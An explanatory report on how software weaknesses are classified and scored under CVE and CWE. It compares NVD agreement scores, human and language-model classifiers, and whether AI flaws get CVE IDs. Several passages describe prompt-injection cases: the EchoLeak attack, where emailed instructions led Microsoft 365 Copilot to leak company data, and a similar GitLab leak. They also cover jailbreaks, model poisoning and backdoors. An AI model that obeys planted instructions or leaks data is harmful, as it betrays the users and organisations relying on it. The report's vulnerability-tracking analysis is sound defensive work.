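VulnCheck, the security company that also tracks CVE totals, is a CNA. NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) gives it a score of 59.5%. NIST had assigned 42 classes to 40 records, two of which had two classes each, and VulnCheck matched 25 of the 42 classes. In 17 of those matches, the two organisations chose the same class. In the other eight, VulnCheck's choice was more specific, such as CWE-121 (stack-based buffer overflow) where NIST had CWE-787. If only identical classes had counted, the score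 would have been 40.5%.

One of the 17 mismatches may be a typing error. VulnCheck entered CWE-1282, a hardware weakness, where NIST chose CWE-1284, which covers failure to check a quantity in the input. Most of the others appear to be differences of judgement.

NVD publishes similar statistics for other CNAs. The table uses its pages for the WordPress plugin CNA Wordfence (2025), GitHub (2025), CISA's civilian-government CNA (2026), Microsoft (2024), the coordination centre CERT/CC (2021) and the security firm Black Lantern Security (2026), and an earlier page for VulnCheck (2024).

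| CNA | Date of report | NIST classes matched | Score | Grade shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | June 2021 | 21 of 44 | 47.7% | Reference |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | 18 of 22 | 81.8% | Reference |
| VulnCheck | July 2024 | 25 of 27 | 92.6% | Reference |
| Wordfence | March 2025 | 38 of 41 | 92.7% | Provider |
| GitHub | April 2025 | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | Provider |
| CISA, civilian government | January 2026 | 20 of 23 | 87.0% | Reference |
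| Black Lantern Security | February 2026 | 1 of 1 | 100% | Reference |
| VulnCheck | July 2026 | 25 of 42 | 59.5% | Provider |

The grades are a poor guide to current agreement. VulnCheck is still a Provider at 59.5% because NVD has suspended downgrades during its enrichment delays. The suspension may also explain why Wordfence and GitHub have the top grade with scores under 95%. Black Lantern Security matched its only class but remains at Reference, as do the other CNAs with fewer than 40 records, probably because NIST requires a minimum amount of data before it raises a grade.

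The scores are also rough. With only 42 classes, VulnCheck's result could move by about 15 percentage points either way by chance, even if those classes were a random sample. They are not, because NIST's analysts see only some of a Provider's records. VulnCheck's score fell from 92.6% to 59.5% in two years, which could mean that its labelling changed, that NIST's did, or that the later records were harder to classify.

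These comparisons score each CNA against NIST's class, which may be wrong. NIST's analysts rely mainly on the public description and linked references, while a supplier can inspect its own code. A CNA that identifies the cause correctly loses a point if the public description leads NIST to a different class. NIST also emails each CNA its audit results so that it can adjust its submissions, and a CNA could raise its score by learning to match NIST's habits, including its mistakes. The comparisons therefore measure consistency with one experienced labeller, which is useful for building an index but doesn't show that the labels are correct.

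### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of records to which two people give the same class. This percentage can be misleadingly high when one class is very common. For example, two people who label WordPress flaws might both choose cross-site scripting most of the time, so they would often agree even if neither read the records carefully.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

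kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement for a class is the share of records that one person assigned to it multiplied by the share that the other person did. The total chance agreement is the sum across all classes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In an invented example, two people each label the same 100 records as either cross-site scripting or SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command. They disagree on ten records, five in each direction.

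| | Mostly cross-site scripting | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose cross-site scripting | 85 | 45 |
| Both choose SQL injection | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the left-hand column, each person chose cross-site scripting for 90 records and SQL injection for 10. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Percentage agreement is the same in both columns, but kappa is much lower where one class dominates.

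Kappa can also make reliable labels look poor. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs of annotators agreed on 95% of labels for app-store reviews, yet kappa was only moderate because the labels were so unbalanced. The study recommends reporting kappa alongside percentage agreement. On the common scale it gives, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. These cut-offs are conventions, and a value that is acceptable for spotting broad trends may be too low for ranking companies.

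If VulnCheck's more specific choices count as matches, the formula gives a chance agreement of about 4% and a kappa of about 0.58 for its 42 pairs of classes. The kappa is close to the raw 59.5% because the labels are spread over some 20 classes, so two people would rarely agree by chance. The correction would matter more for a CNA that mostly sees one type of flaw. Wordfence's 92.7% may partly reflect an easier mix of records.

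### What studies of human labellers have measured

How well people agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people examined programs for particular weaknesses and recorded whether each one was present. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.962. But they already knew which weaknesses to look for, while someone classifying a CVE record has to find the right entry among more than 900 in CWE.

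*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.87 for two researchers who independently labelled 200 code review comments. They decided whether each comment clearly concerned security and met the definition of a weakness on a short list. The short list made the task easier than choosing from all of CWE, and the researchers had agreed on criteria beforehand.

Judging whether there is a security problem at all can be harder. For *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026), two researchers with security experience read 361 comments in which programmers admitted to shortcuts in their code. They judged whether each comment could indicate a security flaw, and their kappa was only 0.34. *VulValidate* (2026) compares two earlier studies in which people checked whether functions in BigVul, a dataset of code labelled as vulnerable, really were vulnerable. The kappa between those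 studies was 0.55.

*Reading Between the Code Lines* also had people choose CWE classes. One researcher assigned classes to 135 of the comments, and a second, who could see those choices, reviewed them and disagreed on only four. This 3% disagreement rate probably understates how often two people working separately would differ, because it is easier to accept a plausible class than to choose the same one independently.

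None of these studies had two people independently choose from the full CWE list for the same set of CVE records. That test would matter most for a shared index, and it would not be difficult to run. Each person would label the records without seeing any existing class, and the researchers would report agreement on the exact class and again after rolling the classes up to a common level of the CWE hierarchy.

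Such a test should also check whether each person gives the same description the same label each time. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), a study of severity scores, found CNAs giving different ratings to vulnerabilities with identical descriptions. In one case, two Microsoft records with the same text were rated Critical and Medium. Some of these pairs may differ in ways the text does not mention. But if one organisation's labels vary from month to month, some of its disagreement with others will come from that variation rather than from a consistent difference in method.

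### Where labels diverge

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) audited NVD's labels in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* They used an AI tool to classify 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software from the description, advisory, fix and surrounding code. NVD's label matched the tool's in 49.70% of cases. In another 31.37% it differed but was defensible, usually because CWE entries overlap. It contradicted the evidence in 3.63%, and the remaining labels fell into none of these groups.

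The 49.70% does not measure NVD's accuracy, because the tool also makes mistakes. It chose the expected class for 85% of 100 vulnerabilities whose classes had been carefully checked. The researchers manually reviewed the 564 labels the tool judged to contradict the evidence and confirmed 434 as wrong, or 2.8% of the whole sample. The true share could be higher, because they did not review every label the tool accepted as closely. Still, the results suggest that outright mistakes are much less common than defensible differences.

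Many of those differences are between a parent class and its child. Two labellers may agree that a program wrote outside its reserved memory, but one may choose CWE-787 while the other chooses CWE-122 because the memory was on the heap. MITRE's *2025 kev insights* uses the same pair to explain why flaws known to have been exploited may carry imprecise classes. Recording both as CWE-787 removes the disagreement but loses the detail about the heap, which a programmer may need to prevent another such flaw.

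Classifiers do more damage when they confuse a flaw's cause with its consequence. Nong and colleagues describe CVE-2026-26014, a flaw in software that encrypts messages with AES-GCM, which needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message under the same key. The software picked nonces at random, so one could repeat, and an attacker could then recover an authentication key and forge messages. NVD labelled the flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, but the mistake was reusing a nonce, which has its own entry, CWE-323. Someone counting nonce mistakes would miss this record, and rolling up would not help, because CWE-323 is not a more detailed kind of CWE-200.

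Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says in the Help Net Security interview *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026) that this confusion is common among people new to CWE. Descriptions encourage it because they often focus on what an attacker can do. According to the CVE Program, Connor Mullaly of MITRE told the October 2025 workshop that a single impact can result from dozens of different weaknesses. A labeller who knows only the impact therefore has to guess the cause. Vocabulary adds to the problem. Summers notes that "authentication" and "authorization" have no universally accepted definitions, and that "memory leak" has several meanings.

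Labellers also disagree when a vulnerability involves a chain of mistakes and they choose different links. For CVE-2026-41361, VulnCheck chose CWE-184, an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, and NIST chose CWE-918, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places it should not. These can both be true of one flaw if a program blocks some dangerous addresses but not others. Log4Shell's CWE-917 and CWE-502 were also two steps of the same attack. Recording every link preserves the information but adds one flaw to several totals, while recording only one requires a rule for choosing it. The same problem would arise if an AI assistant followed a planted instruction and then deleted files, since one developer could easily report the planted instruction and another the deletion.

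In CWE 5.0, MITRE added a way to mark entries that overlap and to state how related entries differ, for example in the behaviour or resource involved. This should make the boundaries between entries clearer to labellers and may reduce some disagreement, but it will not supply facts missing from a description.

A rule that changed one common wrong label into the right one would fix very few records. The 434 errors that Nong and colleagues confirmed involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right classes, and nearly 95% of those pairs occurred only once. In about 80% of cases, the right class belonged to a different family of weaknesses.

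Who made the errors matters most for comparing developers. If every organisation mislabelled flaws at the same rate and in the same way, comparisons would be less precise but would not favour anyone. Nong and colleagues found that label precision varied more between CNAs than between years, projects, programming languages or levels of severity. Some of this variation may come from the kinds of flaws each CNA handles, since labels for injection flaws tended to be more precise than those for memory errors.

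NIST's scores can't be used to compare CNAs directly, because each score compares one CNA with NIST on that CNA's own records. Wordfence and Microsoft, for example, have never had to classify the same 40 flaws. CNAs could be compared directly if they all labeled a public set of records with agreed classes, without seeing those classes first. The CWE-CVE Benchmark project, which has access to unpublished data from earlier Top 25 reviews, planned to release such a set in early 2026.

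## Language models as classifiers of software weaknesses

A single program that labelled every vulnerability would avoid some of the disagreement between human labellers and could process far more records than NIST's analysts can. Language models are now fast and cheap enough to do this. Their accuracy is harder to establish, partly because researchers usually grade them against NVD's own labels.

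### Speed and cost

In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose a class for 318,979 CVE descriptions for about $395, or roughly an eighth of a cent per record. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) used Phi-3.5-mini, which is small enough to train on a single Apple chip. It predicted the class and severity of 36,325 vulnerabilities in 4.9 hours. At that speed, it would take less than 14 hours to process the 100,222 records that VulnCheck had counted by mid-November 2026.

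Automatic classes alone would not have cleared NIST's backlog, though, because choosing classes took up less than a fifth of the analysts' time.

### How a model chooses a class

Some classifiers learn from labelled examples. Mosievskiy fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, by training it further on 234,770 descriptions, each labelled with a class. Given a new description, the model picks the most likely of 205 classes. It can't pick any of the other 700 or so weaknesses in CWE, even when one fits better.

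Other systems work from the text of the CWE entries. CWEAgent, the tool Nong and colleagues built for their audit of NVD's labels, works in five steps:

1. Claude 4.6 Opus summarises each of the 842 entries that MITRE marks Allowed under eight headings, such as root cause, impact and differences from similar weaknesses. It then groups the entries separately under each heading. It does this only once.
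2. For each vulnerability, GPT-5.4-mini reads the description, advisory, fix and relevant code, and writes a summary under the same headings.
3. It finds the closest and second-closest group under each heading and discards entries that fall outside them, which leaves a short list.
4. It scores each remaining entry from 0 to 100, with instructions to judge the mistake and not its consequences. The final ranking combines this score with how well the entry's groups matched.
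5. If no entry is a confident match, it looks for more evidence and tries again, up to three rounds in total.

A flaw in the text editor Vim, CVE-2022-1160, shows why the extra evidence matters. The description mentions only a "heap buffer overflow", and NVD labelled the flaw CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. But the output of a memory-checking tool showed Vim reading past the end of a buffer, and the fix stopped that read, so the right class was CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. A classifier given only the description could not have determined whether the overflow was a read or a write.

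### The tool in MITRE's 2025 review

Chris Madden of Yahoo built the language-model tool that suggested classes during the 2025 Top 25 review. According to MITRE, the tool had access to the whole CWE list and had been trained on sets of accurate labels.

MITRE's assessment was favourable but cautious. Reviewers did not always choose the suggested class, but MITRE considered the suggestions "a good starting point" in some cases. Sometimes the tool appeared to use technical details in linked references that human analysts would probably have missed for lack of time or expertise.

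MITRE did not name the underlying model or report how often reviewers accepted its suggestions. Even an acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because the CNAs saw the suggestions before they answered.

### Accuracy from written descriptions

The table gives the share of records for which each system chose exactly the class in the answer key.

| System | Study | Evidence | Possible classes | Test records | Exact matches |
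|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Mosievskiy, March 2026 | Description | 205 | 1,000 | 75.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | Dixit and colleagues, October 2026 | Description | Any; 512 in the test | 36,325 | 70.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, not fine-tuned | Dixit and colleagues, October 2026 | Description | Any | 2,000 | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, single prompt | Nong and colleagues, August 2026 | CVE record and its sources | 842 | 100 | 46% |
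| Claude 4.6 Opus, single prompt | Nong and colleagues, August 2026 | CVE record and its sources | 842 | 100 | 74% |
| CWEAgent, using GPT-5.4-mini | Nong and colleagues, August 2026 | The same, plus evidence it gathers | 842 | 100 | 85% |

The three studies used different records and different numbers of classes, so their scores can't be used to rank the systems. Nong and colleagues also kept only vulnerabilities whose NVD label two of the researchers agreed was clearly right, which made their test easier than classifying ordinary records. Newer, stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better.

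Comparisons are fairer within a single study. The procedure around a model can evidently matter as much as the model itself. GPT-5.4-mini went from 46% to 85% when CWEAgent gathered evidence for it and had it compare entries one at a time. It also beat the larger Claude 4.6 Opus and cost less, at $0.07 per record against $0.17.

Many descriptions contain words that almost name the weakness class. If a description mentions "SQL injection", a person has already diagnosed the flaw, and the classifier only has to find the matching CWE number. Dixit and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that weighs the words and word pairs in a description, and it scored 67.2%, less than four points behind the fine-tuned model.

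Rare weaknesses are much harder to classify. In Dixit and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned model got only 7.0% right of the 3,023 records whose classes were not among the 100 most common in the training data. In a new list of AI failure types, nearly every class would be rare at first. A system that works from the definitions, as CWEAgent does, would suit such a list better than one that needs hundreds of examples of each class.

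### Accuracy from code

Models do worse when they have to diagnose the flaw themselves. In research presented at the CVE Program's online forum in July 2026, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models were better at telling whether code was vulnerable than at choosing the exact CWE class. They often recognised the general family of weakness but picked the wrong member of it. Okeke concluded that current models can help narrow down the candidates but should not make the final choice. The CVE Program's summary of the talk does not name the models or give their scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

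*Calibration Without Comprehension* (June 2026) reports a harder test using 834 samples of code from the Linux kernel, covering 74 classes. The researchers tried eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, and 15 fine-tuned variants. The best score for detecting vulnerable code was 52.1%, barely better than a coin toss. No model identified the exact class more than 1.3% of the time, which is about the same as random guessing among 74 classes.

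A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong diagnosis. In *Beyond True or False* (February 2026), ten models gave 2,394 correct verdicts on whether code was vulnerable, but 30.3% of these rested on incorrect reasoning. The share was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% with one that included guidance from CWE. A developer who counted only correct verdicts would miss these errors, which matter for classification because a CWE class is supposed to record why code is vulnerable.

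Newer systems detect vulnerabilities much better than the kernel test suggests. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. But the firms were checking whether the flaws were real, so the figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic's models choose CWE classes.

### Errors in the answer key

Most of these scores measure agreement with NVD, whose labels contain errors. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 90%, while one that had learned to reproduce every error would score 100%. Training on NVD's labels encourages classifiers to copy its errors. Alec Summers of MITRE told Help Net Security that models trained on abstract or incorrect labels tend to reproduce the same problems faster and at scale.

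Dixit and colleagues give an example of a sensible answer that counted as an error. The description of CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an NVIDIA driver, mentions unauthorised access to files and limited disclosure of information. The model chose CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, but NVD's class was CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. NVD may well be right, since its analysts can consult other sources, but nothing in the description suggests an out-of-bounds read.

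Mosievskiy tried to improve the answer key by comparing NVD's labels with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two matched exactly on 73.1% of the 244,866 records that had an NVD label, and on 84.5% if a parent class and its child counted as a match. In a hand check of 100 disagreements, Mosievskiy judged Sonnet clearly more accurate in 72 and NVD in 3. The other 25 were ambiguous or had two acceptable answers. This is some evidence that a model can improve on NVD's labels, but Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, was not a CWE specialist, and could see Sonnet's reasoning.

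Mosievskiy then trained RoBERTa on Sonnet's labels, so the model may have learned Sonnet's errors instead of NVD's. It scored 87.4% on a test set limited to records where Sonnet and NVD agreed, well above the 75.6% in the table, which comes from an outside test. Limiting the test set this way removes many errors from the test labels, but also the hardest cases.

CyberSecAI's *cwe overview*, part of an online guide, suggests avoiding doubtful labels by giving a model the CWE definitions and a set of trusted examples. This addresses doubtful labels in the training data, but measuring accuracy still requires a reliable answer key. The CWE-CVE Benchmark project's plan calls for at least five examples of each class where they exist, and for vague records to be marked so that researchers can see whether a tool invents an answer. The plan also requires every label to be "known-good", but defining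 that term is still on the project's to-do list.

### Whether consistent labels are enough

Comparing developers might not require accurate labels, as long as the errors are consistent. If a model misclassified a fifth of every developer's flaws in the same way, the totals would be wrong but the developers could still be compared.

This argument works only if the errors are spread evenly, and CWEAgent's were not. Nong and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge each case where CWEAgent and NVD disagreed. It found CWEAgent wrong on 15.3% of all records, but the rate was 8.9% for records from Wordfence, 17.3% for those from GitHub and 26.3% for those from VulnCheck. The rate varied even more by type of flaw. It was 5.1% for flaws that NVD labelled cross-site scripting and 35.3% for those it labelled missing authorization. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 10 of 100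 test cases, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Differences in how companies write their descriptions can have the same effect. Suppose two companies each have 20 flaws caused by a missing authorization check. One company's descriptions mention the missing check, and a model classifies 18 of them correctly. The other company's descriptions cover only what an attacker could do, and the same model classifies 8 correctly. The first company then appears to make the mistake more than twice as often, even though the model gives identical descriptions the same label. An index built from AI developers' own descriptions would have this problem too.

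Researchers could correct for differences in the model's error rate between companies by having people label a random sample of each company's records and estimating the rate from that sample. People would have to check only a few hundred records per company, although rare classes would need larger samples.

Consistency also depends on every developer using the same model. Of the 100 test vulnerabilities, Claude 4.6 Opus classified 28 more correctly than GPT-5.4-mini, so the two models chose different classes for at least 28 of them. If each developer labelled its failures with its own model, the labels could differ as much as those from human teams.

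Machine labelling makes it easier to update old records when the list changes. According to MITRE, CWE 5.0 added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three. It would be impractical for people to reclassify hundreds of thousands of records after each release, but Mosievskiy's cost figures suggest that a model could do it for a few hundred dollars. Using one model and one version of the list for the whole archive would make trends over time easier to interpret.

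### AI companies as CNAs

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month pilot in which companies that develop the most advanced AI models would become CNAs for vulnerabilities they find in other organisations' software. Each company must provide reproducible evidence, human validation and a complete CWE mapping. It may not assign a CVE ID if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the supplier and may publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

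The CVE Program does not appear to have published the pilot's participants or results. A specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* mentioned Anthropic as a potential CNA, but this does not show that Anthropic joined the pilot.

Anthropic's figures suggest that human validation would be a bottleneck here too. By 2 November 2026, the company had 37,966 candidate findings, of which outside firms had reviewed about 17%. It had also sent 3,225 findings directly to the software's maintainers, with a warning that some might be false positives. A model could assign CWE classes to all 37,966 candidates in a day, but a class is useless if the flaw turns out not to exist.

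The pilot's terms also set no accuracy target for the CWE classes, though they require a complete mapping. They do not specify whether human validation covers the class or only the existence of the flaw. The CVE Program plans a formal review at the end of the six months and could use it to measure accuracy with a blind check of a sample of the records.

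## Which AI problems receive a CVE identifier

The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies covers flaws they find in other organisations' software. For flaws in AI products, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) apply the same rules as for any other product. Under those rules, a data leak caused by a hidden instruction can get a CVE ID, while a false or biased answer normally cannot. The rules do not settle whether a trained model can itself contain a vulnerability. The answer affects which company a flaw counts against and how many flaws a reader would find.

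### What the rules require

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability in two ways. The first is an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) or availability (keeping the system running). The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or implied security policy. The second definition refers to behaviours rather than code, so it could include failures caused by what a model learned in training.

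Version 4.0 of the rules took effect in August 2024, and the CVE Program followed it with version 4.1.0 in May 2025. Several provisions of version 4.0 matter for AI products:

- A vulnerability should have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.
- A CNA must not decide solely on the type of technology, and the rules give artificial intelligence as an example.
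- A CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor.
- Getting past a detection tool should not count unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern.
- A CNA should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists.
- A CNA that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign an ID.

A Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs, can overrule a supplier's refusal to assign an ID. If the responsible CNA declines to give a publicly disclosed flaw an ID, or does not answer within 72 hours, the Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID.

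These provisions leave a lot to judgement, and the programme's AI working group has been trying to narrow the choices. In early January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get IDs, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Two weeks later, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) described a survey that asked the group's members in which cases they would assign one, and the results were "surprisingly mixed".

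The group published a blog post on 18 February 2025 and asked other AI groups and CNAs for comments. It had planned a series on AI terminology, case studies and how the CNA rules apply to AI. According to the CVE Program, a parallel CWE working group that was writing new AI entries for that list also gave feedback. The post explained the group's thinking and did not change what CNAs must do.

By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It focused on prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker acts as an instruction to a model, and on flaws in the software that loads model files. According to the CVE Program, the group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. CNAs must follow any guidance the programme lists among its rules and policies, so a finished playbook could have more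 authority than a blog post. In July 2026 the programme held an online forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and it reported no clear consensus there on how far to change its processes.

### EchoLeak and the boundary it broke

EchoLeak is the nickname of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email instructions that Copilot would follow, causing private data to leave the company without the user clicking anything. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) attributes this to a lack of isolation between trust boundaries, meaning that Copilot did not sufficiently separate a stranger's text from data that only the company's staff should see.

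EchoLeak clearly meets the CVE definition because an attacker could use it to read confidential information. The CNA did not need to establish whether the cause was learned or coded. EchoLeak probably had both kinds of cause, since the model followed an instruction it should have treated as plain text, and the surrounding software gave the model access to private data and a way to send it out.

Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in April 2025, released a fix in May and published the record on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers did not have to install anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

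The EchoLeak record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, tags the product as existing only as a hosted service and has a dash in the field for the affected version. It does not identify the model behind Copilot or show whether Microsoft changed the model, its filters or the surrounding code. A reader can therefore count EchoLeak against Microsoft 365 Copilot but can't use the record to compare models.

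EchoLeak's weakness class has also changed. Microsoft first chose CWE-77, command injection, then replaced it on 20 February 2026 with CWE-74, the broader injection class that contains it, according to the change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which Spain's national cybersecurity institute last modified in August 2025, gives the original CWE-77. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists a similar leak in the software development platform GitLab, where an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue. That record has CWE-1427, an entry written for prompt injection, so a search for exactly that class would return the GitLab flaw but not EchoLeak.

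Microsoft and NIST also disagreed about severity, with scores of 9.3 and 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. NIST judged neither true. The first judgement matters more, as changing it alone would raise NIST's score to 8.6. That judgement depends on where the boundary lies between Copilot and the rest of the company's data, which is hard to establish for an assistant designed to draw on data from across the company.

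### Failures that normally get no identifier

Copilot might invent a rule when an employee asks about parental leave, or favour men when a manager asks it to rank job applicants. Either answer could do real harm, but neither has the security impact that the rules require, because nobody has gained access to data, altered it without permission or interrupted a service.

OpenAI's (2025) policy as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) explicitly excludes "model hallucinations", meaning false statements presented as fact, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It directs people to report both through separate channels.

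Jailbreaks are harder to exclude under the CVE definition than false answers, because they break a policy that the developer set. The definition covers implicit security policies as well as written ones. But people could disagree about whether a ban on, say, instructions for making a weapon is a *security* policy. A CNA could also compare a jailbreak to getting past a detection tool, which the rules usually exclude.

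Companies draw these lines in different places. In Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the researchers examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18%, or 48 vendors, mentioned AI risks. The policies that addressed AI problems accepted them at very different rates:

| Problem | Share of policies that accept reports |
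|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

These figures show that vendors are least willing to accept reports about the content of a model's output. They do not measure eligibility for a CVE ID, because a company can accept a report, and even pay for it, without assigning one. Piao and colleagues also linked 320 public AI incidents to vendors in their sample and found that most concerned content safety. CVE records therefore tend to leave out the type of AI failure that the public hears about most.

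Even a clear security flaw may get no ID if it is on a company's own servers. OpenAI generally assigns IDs for software it distributes, not for server-side issues, and its policy covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. EchoLeak was a server-side flaw, so a similar leak in ChatGPT would probably get no ID from OpenAI, although a Root could step in once someone had made it public. If Microsoft had twenty such records and OpenAI none, the difference could come entirely from their policies. In *No CVE, no problem?*, written for the security company Zafran, Keller blames inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs on the lack of an agreed standard for AI vulnerabilities.

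### Whether a model can contain a vulnerability

A hypothetical example shows how the positions in this dispute differ. A company publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training) of a face-recognition model, and two other companies build login products on it. A tester then finds that the model mistakes anyone wearing glasses with a certain printed pattern for the account's owner. The model may have learned this error by accident, in which case exploiting it is called evasion, or a saboteur may have caused it by planting photographs in the training data, which is called poisoning.

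Either way, an intruder can get into someone else's account, so the example has a security impact. The disagreement is about which product is vulnerable.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. In its view, a model that misreads a manipulated image is applying its parameters as trained, and the failure lies in the application that did not detect or limit such inputs. In the glasses example, any IDs would go to the two login products, which let people in based only on the model's output.

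NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the flaw is in the application that passes unsafe text to a database, not in the database itself. The comparison is only partly convincing. Programmers have a dependable way to keep a user's text separate from a database command, so it is reasonable to blame those who don't use it. The makers of the login products have no equally dependable way to recognise every pair of glasses that could fool the model. They could also require a password, but that would limit the damage without correcting the model.

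The second question raises a better argument. Researchers can fool most image classifiers with some input, and an ID that only restated this would help nobody. But the tester's pattern might work only on this set of weights. Both login companies would then know from the ID that they should replace a particular file, which is the kind of help NVIDIA wants an ID to give.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. It accepts that these may deserve an ID because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track, though it often prefers other supply-chain protections. Eligibility then depends on how the error got into the model. The tester can see that the glasses work but not why, and the remedy is the same whether or not the model was poisoned. An ID might therefore have to wait for an investigation that the model's developer may be unable or unwilling to carry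 out.

Jonathan Spring worked on vulnerability coordination at Carnegie Mellon University before joining CISA. His post with Lai, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, argues that AI is a type of software system and that its engineers must adopt identifiers such as CVE IDs. The post also asks for models and their data to appear in software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components. If a face-recognition model is a listed component with a known defect, giving that defect an ID is natural.

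Lai and Spring consider inputs that force a misclassification similar in concept to ordinary input-checking failures but different in practice. They also point out that attackers can often achieve the same goal by exploiting conventional flaws in the surrounding system.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues explored what would happen if CVE IDs were available for machine learning in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020). They considered IDs for algorithms and for model objects, meaning particular trained models. Algorithm IDs have a precedent, since MD5, an algorithm once widely used to check that files were genuine, has a CVE ID. In the glasses example, though, an ID for the algorithm could apply to almost every face-recognition product and might never be resolved. An ID for the model object would apply to one set of weights, and both login products would share it.

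They also explain that scanning tools look up products by CVE ID, and that when US federal rules require agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in NVD, which requires an ID. A defect without an ID can be widely known among researchers without the people who maintain the affected systems ever learning of it.

The StackAware consultancy's podcast *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* rejected CISA's proposal because CVE already produces a lot of noise and AI systems do not behave the same way every time. The objection about noise has become stronger as the number of records has grown. Inconsistent behavior is a weaker objection, since CVE has long included race conditions, timing errors that an attacker may trigger in only a few attempts out of many.

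*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, agrees with Spring that AI flaws need identifiers but considers poisoning and evasion outside CVE's traditional scope. The company argues that CVE has covered vulnerabilities but not malicious components such as backdoored models or poisoned datasets, and it wants the programme to expand.

The written rules are more permissive than that. They allow a CNA to treat a sabotaged product as vulnerable, and the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils received an ID. A published model with planted behaviour looks like a similar case. A poisoned dataset is less certain to qualify, because a CNA would first have to accept the dataset as a product. An evasion pattern that opens other people's accounts fits the definition of a vulnerability reasonably well. Palo Alto Networks may be right about what CNAs usually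 do, but the rules do not require it.

The positions lead to different records for the same pair of glasses:

| Position | Accidental error | Planted error | IDs across the two login products |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Any ID goes to the login products | The model may get an ID | Up to two if accidental, one if planted |
| Spring and colleagues, model-object version | The model gets an ID | The model gets an ID | One |
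| Palo Alto Networks | Outside CVE at present | Outside CVE at present | None at present |
| CNA rules | The CNA decides | The CNA decides | One if weights count as shared code, otherwise two |

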